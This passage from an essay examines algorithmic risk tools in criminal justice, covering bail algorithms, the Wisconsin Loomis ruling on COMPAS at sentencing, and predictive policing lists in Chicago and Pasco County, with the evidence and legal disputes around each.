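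The formula also raises a problem for the New York simulation. A missed hearing wastes the court's time and may delay justice for a victim, but a defendant held in jail for weeks can lose his job and his home. If jail does more harm than the missed hearing, even a perfect forecast can't justify jailing someone for it, because *p* can't exceed 1. A defendant who flees for good does much more harm, but he isn't typical of people who miss court dates. A text message reminder might work as well as jail for many of the others, but an algorithm that chooses only between jail and release can't recommend one.

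### The same rule for everyone

Some supporters of algorithms care less about accuracy than about equal treatment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), objects to what he calls noise, which is variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Two defendants with the same record and charge may get different bail because they came before different judges. An algorithm given the same facts twice produces the same answer.

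In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which needs no money up front, and bail that the defendant had to pay. For 17 of the 21, a small decision tree could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions, leaving aside cases that no simple rule explained. Always predicting refusal would have done nearly as well overall, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases.

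When the same magistrate decided two similar cases, the outcomes matched 76% of the time, compared with about 55% when different magistrates decided them. The researchers' models suggest that two of the magistrates would disagree on 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger, a group that includes Cole.

If magistrates already follow fairly simple rules, each is applying a private algorithm that no legislature voted for and no defendant can read. A published rule that elected representatives adopted and that applies equally to everyone seems to have a better claim to authority than 21 unpublished ones. This is the strongest argument for automation, because it would hold even if the algorithm forecast no better than the average judge.

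*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates that differences in risk explain only about a third of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City, and that the rest came from release decisions that treated equally risky people differently. Giving judges advice may not fix this. New York redesigned its release assessment to inform judges rather than replace them, according to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC’s Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021). Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the 2018 simulation, acknowledge funding for work on an algorithm for the city. A later study found that judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation of release when the defendant was Black, according to Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*. Judges in Kentucky overrode their tool in a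 similar pattern.

But a consistent rule can still be a bad one. The software that ICE altered in 2017 treated immigrants consistently by never recommending release. A harsh algorithm also affects every defendant in the city, not just those who come before one harsh judge. Even without information about race, an algorithm can recommend release less often for Black defendants than for equally risky white defendants, because other facts on a record are related to race. Christopher Slobogin, a legal scholar, defends risk tools in *Just Algorithms* (2021) as a way to reduce jail and prison populations, but he accepts that they need regulation. He would require them to address the relevant legal question, forecast accurately and treat people fairly.

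The same rule can also treat people unequally when it lacks relevant facts. Manchanda and colleagues examined a sample of the decisions that no simple rule could explain. In every one, they found an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that wasn't in the database. Some of these magistrates apparently had good reasons for decisions that looked arbitrary in the data. An algorithm would have treated those defendants the same as everyone with a similar record, even when the record was wrong.

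A legislature could get some of the benefits of consistency without automation. It could publish a rule for judges to follow, require written reasons for departures, and have someone check whether the departures favour one group. Kentucky published a rule and required written reasons, but its judges drifted back to their old habits. Checking the departures might have helped, because nobody could see their racial pattern until a researcher compared thousands of cases.

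### Claims to a human decision

Some people would object to an algorithm jailing them even if it was accurate and treated everyone alike, because they think a person should make that decision. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), examines the main grounds for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. If people want a human because machines make mistakes, they should prefer the machine wherever it makes fewer. If they want a chance to participate, a hearing might provide it, but many bail hearings last only a few minutes, and the defendant may hardly speak. Huq proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which a court could enforce when a tool is inaccurate, discriminates or violates due process.

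Huq is persuasive about accuracy, but the demand for reasons is harder to dismiss. Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its forecasts, so a defendant could spend his appeal disproving a reason that had nothing to do with why he was in jail. Judges also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and there is plenty of psychological evidence that people misunderstand their own motives. But a judge's stated reasons still have a legal use, because a higher court can overturn an order if they are false or inadequate. The PSA avoids this problem because anyone can add up Cole's points and see why he scored a 4. The objection therefore applies to opaque systems rather than to algorithms in general. A court that insisted on simple tools might lose little accuracy, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only mixed evidence that machine learning forecasts crime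 better than older methods do.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines made better decisions. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. An algorithm can't be jailed or lose a job for missing a week of work, but the judge who jails Cole could one day face a criminal charge herself, and she ought to decide with that in mind.

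A supporter of automation can reply that the reversal of roles between judge and defendant is mostly theoretical, since few judges will ever wait in a cell because they can't raise $500. The legislators who adopt an algorithm would also be scored by it if they were arrested. But they would have chosen the rule years earlier, without seeing anyone it would jail. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want the person who makes the decision to face the defendant and recognise that their positions could have been reversed. This seems valuable, though it is hard to say how much extra jailing it is worth. If a human judge needlessly jails 20 people whom an algorithm would have released, those people might reasonably prefer the algorithm.

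Manchanda and colleagues, who don't propose replacing judges, give a more practical reason for keeping a human involved. They argue that defendants always need someone to turn to when the algorithm is wrong, the data are wrong, or the case is unusual. If the database shows that Cole missed a hearing last year but not that he was in hospital at the time, he needs to be able to tell someone who has the power to release him. That person could review the algorithm's decision afterwards, but if Cole is already in jail, he could lose his job while he waits.

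## Risk scores at sentencing: State v. Loomis

If Cole pleads guilty to stealing the car, the conviction gives a judge authority to punish him, so the state no longer needs a forecast to justify locking him up. It also means Mayson's comparison with people who have done nothing no longer helps him. But the judge's authority comes from the theft, which leaves open whether a judge may add or remove months because of crimes Cole might commit later. The best-known American ruling on that question is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

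### A guilty plea in La Crosse

In early 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five crimes connected to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. They believed he had driven the car during the shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterward. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

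A corrections officer then wrote a presentence report, which gives the judge background on the defendant, and attached an assessment from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence.

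The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, the risk tools, and Loomis's history, including his record under earlier supervision. He also found the prosecutors' account of the shooting more believable than Loomis's. Horne sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half.

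### Three complaints

Loomis argued that using the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He first complained that he couldn't check their accuracy. Unlike the PSA's points, Northpointe's formula is a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor Horne could find out how much each fact counted. The court answered that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge and could correct any of its 21 answers about his record, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests.

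Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* separates a defendant's right to know the scores from the right to know how the tool computes them, and Loomis had only the scores. He could have challenged an arrest that belonged to somebody else, but he had no way to show that the tool gave arrests too much weight. The secret formula also doesn't seem to have predicted especially well. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did as well as COMPAS.

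Loomis's second complaint was that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualised sentence, because COMPAS describes groups. The court agreed that it does, and quoted Wisconsin's corrections department, which acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court thought such a score would raise a constitutional problem if it determined the sentence, but not if the judge weighed it with other facts and was free to disregard it.

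Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took account of his gender. Because the formula was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how it did so. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would be less accurate for both, and it found no proof that Horne himself had relied on gender. Loomis hadn't argued that the tool violated equal protection, the constitutional rule under which courts usually examine unequal treatment of men and women, so the court didn't decide whether it did.

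### The rule

Loomis lost, but the court limited what judges may do with a COMPAS score. They may treat it as one relevant factor in:

- diverting a low-risk offender who would otherwise go to prison to some alternative
- assessing whether an offender can live safely and effectively under supervision in the community
- setting the terms of probation and supervision, and the response if the offender breaks them

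Under Loomis, judges may not use a risk score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and warn the judge that:

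- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs facts and calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change
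- its designers meant it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The limits are hard to apply when a defendant is on the border between prison and probation, because asking whether he would be safe in the community is nearly the same as asking whether he should go to prison. A judge may use a score to help answer the first question but may not let it determine the answer to the second, which is consistent only if "determine" means settling the matter more or less alone. The rule also favours leniency, since it expressly allows a low score to help keep someone out of prison but has no matching provision for using a high score to imprison someone.

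The warnings may not change much. A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), points out that they don't specify how far judges should discount a score. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" can't tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4. The comment also describes anchoring, the tendency to shift later judgments towards an available number, even if it is weak evidence. People can do this without noticing, so a warning does little to prevent it.

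Abrahamson would have gone beyond warnings and required judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. Her own court would have struggled to do this. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and they had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it.

### Whether an appeal court could tell

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court has to apply that distinction by reading a transcript. In Loomis's case, it also had a statement from Horne. When Loomis asked for a new sentence, Horne said the original sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the assessment. The majority accepted this and concluded that Horne had given the scores little or no weight, but the Harvard comment describes the sentence as based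 in part on them.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) argue in *Making a Murderer* that whether the scores mattered depends on what Horne would have done with different scores. He said only what he would have done with no scores. If low scores would have persuaded him to try probation, then the scores mattered, even if he would have chosen prison without any. Nobody asked him about different scores, and even an honest judge might not know the answer.

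The requirement to name independent factors helps less than it should, because COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history. A judge who cites a long record and then a high score may be counting the same arrests twice. An appeal court can catch a judge who gives no reason except the score. But there is nearly always a record to cite, so the court will seldom catch a judge who chose prison over probation because of the score and then sincerely explained the sentence by the defendant's past.

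### Forecasts and desert

A court isn't allowed to punish anyone before trial, so at that stage it doesn't weigh what the defendant deserves against the forecast. At sentencing, what the defendant deserves is also relevant, because retribution is one of the purposes the Wisconsin court listed, along with deterrence, rehabilitation and keeping offenders away from the public. On a purely retributive view, a sentence should match the seriousness of the crime already committed and the offender's blame for it, and a forecast of future crime affects neither.

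The same fact can raise a defendant's risk score and reduce the punishment he deserves. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old with similar records steal a car together. The younger man will usually get the higher risk score, because age is one of the best predictors of crime. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame.

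Many theories of sentencing combine desert and risk. In the version associated with the legal scholar Norval Morris, desert sets the outer limits of the sentence, and the judge chooses a point between them based on other considerations, including risk. If stealing a car deserves between one and three years, a judge could give a low-risk thief one year and a high-risk thief three, and neither would get more than he deserved.

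The case for using forecasts to shorten sentences is fairly strong. If what an offender deserves sets only an upper limit on his sentence, giving a low-risk offender less does nobody an injustice. The American Bar Association has also warned that mixing low-risk offenders with higher-risk ones can make them more likely to reoffend, so keeping them out of prison may protect the public. There is also a case for using forecasts to lengthen sentences, because prison places are limited and using more of them for people who would otherwise attack someone protects victims who have done nothing to deserve the risk. This argument is weaker when the longer sentence exceeds what the crime deserves, because the offender is then serving extra time for something he hasn't done.

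Some reformers would allow scores to shorten sentences but never to lengthen them. This protects defendants less than it seems to, because a legislature can raise the ordinary sentence to leave room for reductions. A state where car thieves normally get three years, but one if they are low risk, imposes the same sentences as a state where they normally get one year, but three if they are high risk. The lower sentence is a real reduction only if the legislature first sets the ordinary sentence by what the crime deserves.

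### What judges did in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines to divert a large share of low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges still made the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019).

The researchers compared many defendants whose scores fell just on either side of a threshold, which an appeal court cannot do with one transcript. These defendants were almost equally risky, but the guidelines recommended different treatment for them. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders whose scores were just high enough to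 permit a longer sentence got sentences 34% longer than those just below the line. So the scores changed sentences, though a judge in any one case could have cited other reasons.

Judges still often departed from the tool's recommendations. They diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders it recommended for diversion, and they were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Relative to older defendants, the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, those increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

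For nonviolent offenders, total incarceration stayed about the same. Judges shifted it from people with low scores to people with high ones, which should have reduced crime if the scores gave judges new information. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. One reason is that judges were lenient towards young offenders, and so disregarded age, one of the tool's best predictors. Another is that reoffending is hard to forecast. Even the researchers' own model, built under ideal conditions, explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

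Not all of these overrides are errors. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may know that he is high-risk and think he deserves another chance. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research, including the New York bail simulation, may have overestimated how often judges forecast badly, because some apparent mistakes are choices of this kind. In the published version of their study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they also take the pattern of overrides as a sign that judges had other objectives.

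Some departures are harder to defend. Across the state, the researchers found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps in sentencing, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But the gaps grew in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score, as judges were in Kentucky's bail cases.

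Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, although the tool could only authorise increases. Stevenson and Doleac tentatively suggest that a low score may give a judge some protection from the political scandal that could follow if a rapist who was treated leniently attacks again. Judges appeared to use the scores less over the years, apparently because they didn't find them very useful.

### COMPAS and race

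The dispute over COMPAS concerns the scores themselves as well as how judges use them. In 2016, ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and other critics objected that comparing these error rates is misleading when the groups have different base rates of recorded reoffending. The disagreement is partly arithmetic. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and in both groups its high-risk flag is right 60% of the time and catches 60% of the reoffenders. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them and 200 others, which is 40% of those who would not have reoffended. If 300 people in the second group reoffend, it flags 180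 of them and 120 others, which is only 17% of those who would not have. Designers could bring the 40% and the 17% together, but only by making the flag less reliable for one group or missing more of its reoffenders. When base rates differ, no tool that makes both kinds of mistake can equalise all three measures, so someone has to choose which matters most. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that the base rates in this argument are rates of arrest, not of crime. In their own analysis, race itself raised COMPAS scores, and they argue that correcting for this need not make forecasts of violent crime less accurate. That weakens the claim that fairer scores make the public less safe, but the trade-off between the three measures remains wherever base rates really differ.

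### Scores that help to make themselves true

A tool's record of correct forecasts can also mislead. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, whom police arrest for possessing methamphetamine with intent to sell. A tool rates him high risk, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum sentence of five years. In prison a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release he kills a man who owes the gang money.

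Terrell would never have met the gang on probation, but anyone checking the tool would count his high-risk rating as correct because he killed someone. Detention before trial only hides a tool's false positives, but prison followed by release can lead a person wrongly rated high risk to offend, which makes the rating look correct.

The argument requires that scores influence who goes to prison and that prison makes some people more likely to offend. Virginia's thresholds are good evidence for the first claim. For the second, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than similar people who received suspended or community sentences. They also point to plausible causes, such as lost jobs, broken family ties and contact with other criminals.

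Stevenson and Doleac looked for this effect in Virginia and didn't find it. Among defendants near the thresholds, incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. This is strong evidence against the view that self-fulfilling scores are common. Scores could still be self-fulfilling for some people, because average reoffending can fall even if a minority, perhaps first offenders like Terrell, become more likely to reoffend. Part of the reduction is presumably because people in prison have few chances to commit crimes outside it.

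Even a modest effect could distort the next tool. Suppose judges once believed, wrongly, that some trait made people dangerous, and sent more people with that trait to prison. If prison then made them more likely to reoffend, designers using those records would find that the trait did predict crime. The study of Wisconsin's population that the Loomis warnings mention could confirm the forecast without revealing that the sentences had helped make it true. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to separate the causes of reoffending that depend on the forecast from those that don't, and to base scores only on the latter. Few courts have the data this would take. They don't conclude that courts should give up the tools, since a judge's private hunch can be self-fulfilling too and is much harder to study.

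### Courts since Loomis

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) described the issue as whether a judge may consider a risk score without basing the sentence on it. The Court declined the case that year, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the state court's ruling binds only Wisconsin.

Iowa's courts have faced the same complaint several times and have mostly avoided the constitutional question. In 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court decided three cases about a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised. In one, the trial judge had cited the defendant's risk level as the reason for rejecting a plea agreement, then imposed a prison term of up to ten years. That looks much more like reliance than anything Horne told Loomis. But the court didn't rule on whether it was constitutional, because none of the three defendants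 had properly raised the objection at sentencing (American Judges Association, *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, 2018). A defendant therefore has to challenge the score at that hearing, often with little idea of how the tool works.

In *State v. Headley* (2019), the same court found that a judge had not abused his discretion by considering risk tools. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2020) quoted its reasoning, that the tools "provide pertinent information that a sentencing judge may consider", when it rejected a similar claim. In October 2021 the Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) upheld another sentence because state law allows such information. Pertinence is an easy standard to meet, and a score can be pertinent both to choosing a treatment programme and to choosing between probation and prison, two uses the Wisconsin court had tried to keep separate.

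A justice of the Michigan Supreme Court (2021) raised a more basic doubt about COMPAS. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but the justice found it unclear what it would mean to measure the accuracy of such a prediction. A defendant can prove a mistake if the report lists 12 arrests and there were 11, but at the hearing he can't disprove a 70% chance of reoffending. Even if he never reoffended, that wouldn't disprove it, because 30 of every 100 people with that score are expected not to reoffend. He could challenge the tool's record across many people, but he is unlikely to have the data he would need. *Predicting Future Criminals* (Lu, 2025) still describes legal precedent on these tools as relatively limited and treats Loomis as the foundational framework, though only at state level.

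## Police lists of likely offenders: Chicago and Pasco County

Police in Chicago and in Pasco County, Florida, listed people they expected to be involved in crime and sent officers to find them, often without evidence of any particular offence. No judge had to approve the lists, and the people on them had no hearing at which to object. Loomis's risk scores, by contrast, could affect his sentence only through a judge, and he could appeal.

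### Forecasting who would be killed

The Chicago Police Department wanted to identify the people most likely to be involved in gun violence, as shooters or victims. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built a series of models for it, and the department called the result the Strategic Subject List. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

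That version forecast only who would be murdered, and it used two kinds of link to past murder victims. If police once arrested Cole with a friend who was later murdered, Cole has a first-degree link. If the friend is alive but police once arrested him with a third man who was later murdered, Cole has a second-degree link. The model counted both kinds of link over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and used no information about whether Cole had ever hurt anyone.

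In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. It had planned to include the 20 highest scorers in each police district, plus everyone above a certain score, but headquarters staff changed the selection using their own police intelligence. About 96% of those listed were men and 77% were Black. Their average age at their last arrest was about 23.

Headquarters called the people on the list "persons of interest" and left district commanders to decide what to do about them. Some commanders sent officers to listed people's homes, others told officers to make contact if they happened to notice a listed person, and some did both. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and the list did not come up in two-thirds of them. When senior officers gave advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer. Some of the police were treating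 a forecast that a person might be murdered as a reason to lock that person up.

### What the pilot changed

To measure the list's effect, Saunders and colleagues needed to compare the people on it with similar people who weren't. The department refused to choose names at random, but its own selection had left out many people with high scores. The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a murder victim. They gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest record and score, and adjusted for the differences that remained. The weighted group provided about as much statistical information as 273 people.

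The researchers found no significant difference in how often the two groups were murdered or shot over the next year. The estimated odds of being shot were about 20% lower for listed people, but shootings were so few that the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of more than 60% to a rise of about 75%. The study may therefore have missed a benefit. Citywide murders fell after the pilot began, but the researchers found drops at least as large when they tested false starting dates from the previous six months, so the decline had started earlier.

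Listed people were about 50% more likely to have a recorded contact with police, and nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The extra contact didn't explain the arrests. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that is right, the list may have helped to solve some shootings, but by treating possible victims as suspects. The arrest estimate is shaky because it depends on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group. Headquarters staff may also have listed people they already suspected of violence, which the researchers couldn't fully correct for.

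The forecasts did identify people at higher risk. Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered within a year, a rate 233 times that of the average Chicago resident. But 402 of the city's 405 murder victims were not on the list. During the same year, 29 listed people were victims of a shooting or arrested for one. Nine were arrested, so at least 20 were victims. A listed person whom an officer met was therefore unlikely to become either a victim or a suspect that year, but was more likely to become a victim than a suspect.

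### Almost 400,000 scores

When RAND published its evaluation, the department said it was already using the fifth version of the model. The model's designers had reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This was a reasonable reply to criticism of the early model's accuracy, but officers couldn't have learned from a better forecast what to do at someone's door. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither RAND nor the department ever evaluated versions two to five.

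The fifth version forecast whether a person would be the shooter or the victim in a shooting over the next 18 months. It no longer used links to murder victims. Its eight inputs were:

- age at the latest arrest
- times the person had been shot
- times the person had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery
- arrests for violence
- arrests for weapons offences
- arrests for drugs
- gang affiliation
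- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the charge. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. People who had been shot but never arrested had no score, because the department gave identification numbers to people it arrested and not to victims. The programme therefore missed some of the people it most needed to protect.

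The inspector general judged the scores unreliable. The department didn't update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who stayed out of trouble during that time kept his old score. The model also counted arrests that ended in an acquittal or no charge. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and from 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data showed that 16% were confirmed members.

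Several senior officers told the inspector general's staff that the scores were meant only for choosing people to visit with warnings and offers of social services. But the department's written orders listed a high score as one of ten possible criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution. A person who had received a visit could also face harsher charges if police arrested him again.

The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, soon after its federal funding ended. It had received $3.8 million in grants to develop the models but had never obtained a copy of the final one, so it couldn't have continued the programme without the designers' help.

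### Points in Pasco County

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County in 2011 and promised to stop crime, mainly burglary and theft, before it happened. *Targeted*, an investigation for the *Tampa Bay Times* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), describes how the sheriff's office chose people it called "prolific offenders". A computer gave people points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Missing a court date raised the score, as did appearing in five or more police reports, including as a witness or victim.

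Cole's arrest for stealing a car would have earned him points in Pasco County even if someone else turned out to have taken it, and his missed hearing would have added more. Every three months the computer produced a pool of candidates, and analysts picked about 100 by hand. The office's manual described prolific offenders as "not likely to reform", but the analysts could not know that, and some of the people they chose were children with one or two arrests. The manual included no way for people to find out whether they were on the list or to appeal.

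The office used school records to make a separate list of children. The Tampa Bay Times reported that the office combined pupils' grades, attendance and discipline records with child-welfare files and its own data, then rated children in 16 categories. A single D, three absences in a quarter or a history of being abused was enough for an "at risk" rating. The office didn't tell the 420 children on the list or their parents, and the schools superintendent said he hadn't known the data was being used this way.

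The office said it used the list only to help school deputies offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and free clothes. It also said the list was meant to identify children at risk of truancy, self-harm or abuse. But its manual repeatedly described the aim as finding likely future criminals, and encouraged school deputies to use their relationships with pupils to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". The criminologist David Kennedy told the newspaper that the vast majority of the children flagged would never get into serious trouble. A child with an abusive father might benefit from a deputy's attention, but not if the deputy is also gathering information for the next investigation.

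A federal investigation into the use of school data was under way by July 2021, according to WUSF's *After making few changes Pasco sheriff continues controversial policing tactics* (2021).

### Visits, citations and arrests

In five years the office put almost 1,000 people on its main list, at least a tenth of them under 18. Between September 2015 and the newspaper's investigation in 2020, deputies checked on listed people more than 12,500 times. Rio Wojtecki was 15 when the office added him to the list, nearly a year after his only arrest, for stealing motorised bicycles from carports. He already had a juvenile probation officer. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months, and also looked for him at his gym and his mother's workplace. They acknowledged more than once that he was staying out of trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was on the list.

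Former deputies told McGrory and Bedi that when families wouldn't cooperate, deputies looked for violations of local property rules. They cited people for long grass and missing house numbers, and one listed teenager's mother was fined $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her backyard. A deputy told Tammy Heilman, whose son was also on the list, that if people in a household were committing crimes, his orders were to enforce the law "for every single violation that person commits."

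Some visits led to arrests. A former corporal said his team arrested Robert Jones because they couldn't get to his son and a friend, who refused to come out of the house. The friend was 17 and had been smoking a cigarette. Prosecutors dropped the charges. Heilman's two arrests are harder to assess. She pleaded guilty both times, and *Defendant Sheriff Nocco’s Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023), the sheriff's main legal defence, maintains that neither arrest arose from a check. According to the motion, deputies arrested her first for lying to them about a burglary and later for hitting a deputy with a screen door.

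The sheriff's lawyers also argued that deputies usually just knocked, spoke to whoever answered and left, and that the plaintiffs had picked a handful of bad incidents out of hundreds. Most of the 21 families the reporters interviewed found the visits unhelpful or unbearable, but two parents said they were glad of the deputies' help with their children. The office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries and thefts. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest neighbouring jurisdictions, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. County-wide figures can't isolate the effect of one programme, but they give little support to the claim that the visits prevented crime.

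### What the sheriff's office conceded

Heilman, Jones and two other residents sued the sheriff in March 2021, with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. Their *Plaintiffs’ Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) accused his office of punishing people "for crimes they have not yet committed and may never commit". To win damages from the office, they had to show that an official policy or a settled custom, and not just one deputy's bad behaviour, had caused violations of their rights.

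This requirement gave the office a defence. Its written policy required at least one check a month but didn't specify how many deputies should go, at what hour or how they should behave. The sheriff's lawyers therefore argued that no policy had caused any violation, and that the checks varied too much to amount to a custom. Giving deputies so much discretion had made it harder to hold the office responsible for how they used it.

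The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in its *Order* (2024), agreed that the written policies weren't unconstitutional on their face. It left for trial whether the checks, as carried out, had violated the residents' privacy at home, interfered with family life or denied them fair procedure. The plaintiffs had compared being on the list to probation without a conviction. The court sided with the sheriff on some points, including that his conduct didn't "shock the conscience", a demanding test for abuse of government power.

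The two sides settled in December 2024, shortly before the trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) records that police may knock on an innocent person's door as any member of the public may. It then states that the checks at the plaintiffs' homes:

- "exceeded that implied license, including visits at night"
- "directly and substantially interfered with the Plaintiffs’ right of intimate association", which protects family relationships
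- "interfered with Plaintiffs’ liberty interests"

The sheriff also stated that he had "absolutely and unambiguously discontinued" listing prolific offenders and repeatedly visiting them or their families without suspicion of a crime, and promised not to return to a substantially similar practice. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund.

*Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the Institute for Justice's announcement of the settlement, says the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution. The agreement itself is more guarded. It says the checks went beyond what the law allows police to do at someone's door and interfered with protected rights, but also that the sheriff "denies liability" and that the deal is a compromise of disputed claims. His office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said it would never apologise for keeping the community safe, in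 a statement quoted in Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). No court ruled on whether the checks were constitutional.

### How a list can confirm itself

Suppose analysts in Pasco County list 100 people and leave off another 100 who behave the same way. Each group commits 200 offences in a year. Deputies keep visiting the listed people and questioning their friends, so they make arrests for 30% of that group's offences, compared with 10% of the other group's. That produces 60 arrests among the listed people and 20 among the others. The listed people now look three times as criminal, and their arrests add points to their next scores, which helps keep them on the list.

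This kind of feedback needs only a difference in what police notice and record, not a change in behaviour like Terrell's when his prison sentence pushed him into a gang. Pasco's scoring rules could have made the feedback worse, because a listed adult who was cited for long grass and then missed the hearing would have received a higher score. The school list had a similar weakness. Discipline records counted against a child, and a civil rights lawyer told the *Tampa Bay Times* that school deputies would probably watch flagged children more closely, which could lead to more discipline.

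In *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (mathbabe, 2016), the data scientist Cathy O'Neil criticizes Chicago police for citing the share of arrested people who were on their list as evidence that it was accurate. If officers look for suspects on the list, some of those arrests may result from the list itself. Saunders and colleagues' findings suggest that the list did lead to some arrests for shootings, but they found no significant rise in arrests overall, so this effect may have been fairly weak during the pilot.

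A more reliable test would count how many listed people were shot, because being watched by police doesn't make a person more likely to be treated for a gunshot wound. But a programme that protected people would make its own forecasts look wrong. To know whether a list works, police need a comparison group, and neither force set one up.

### Help, warnings and harassment

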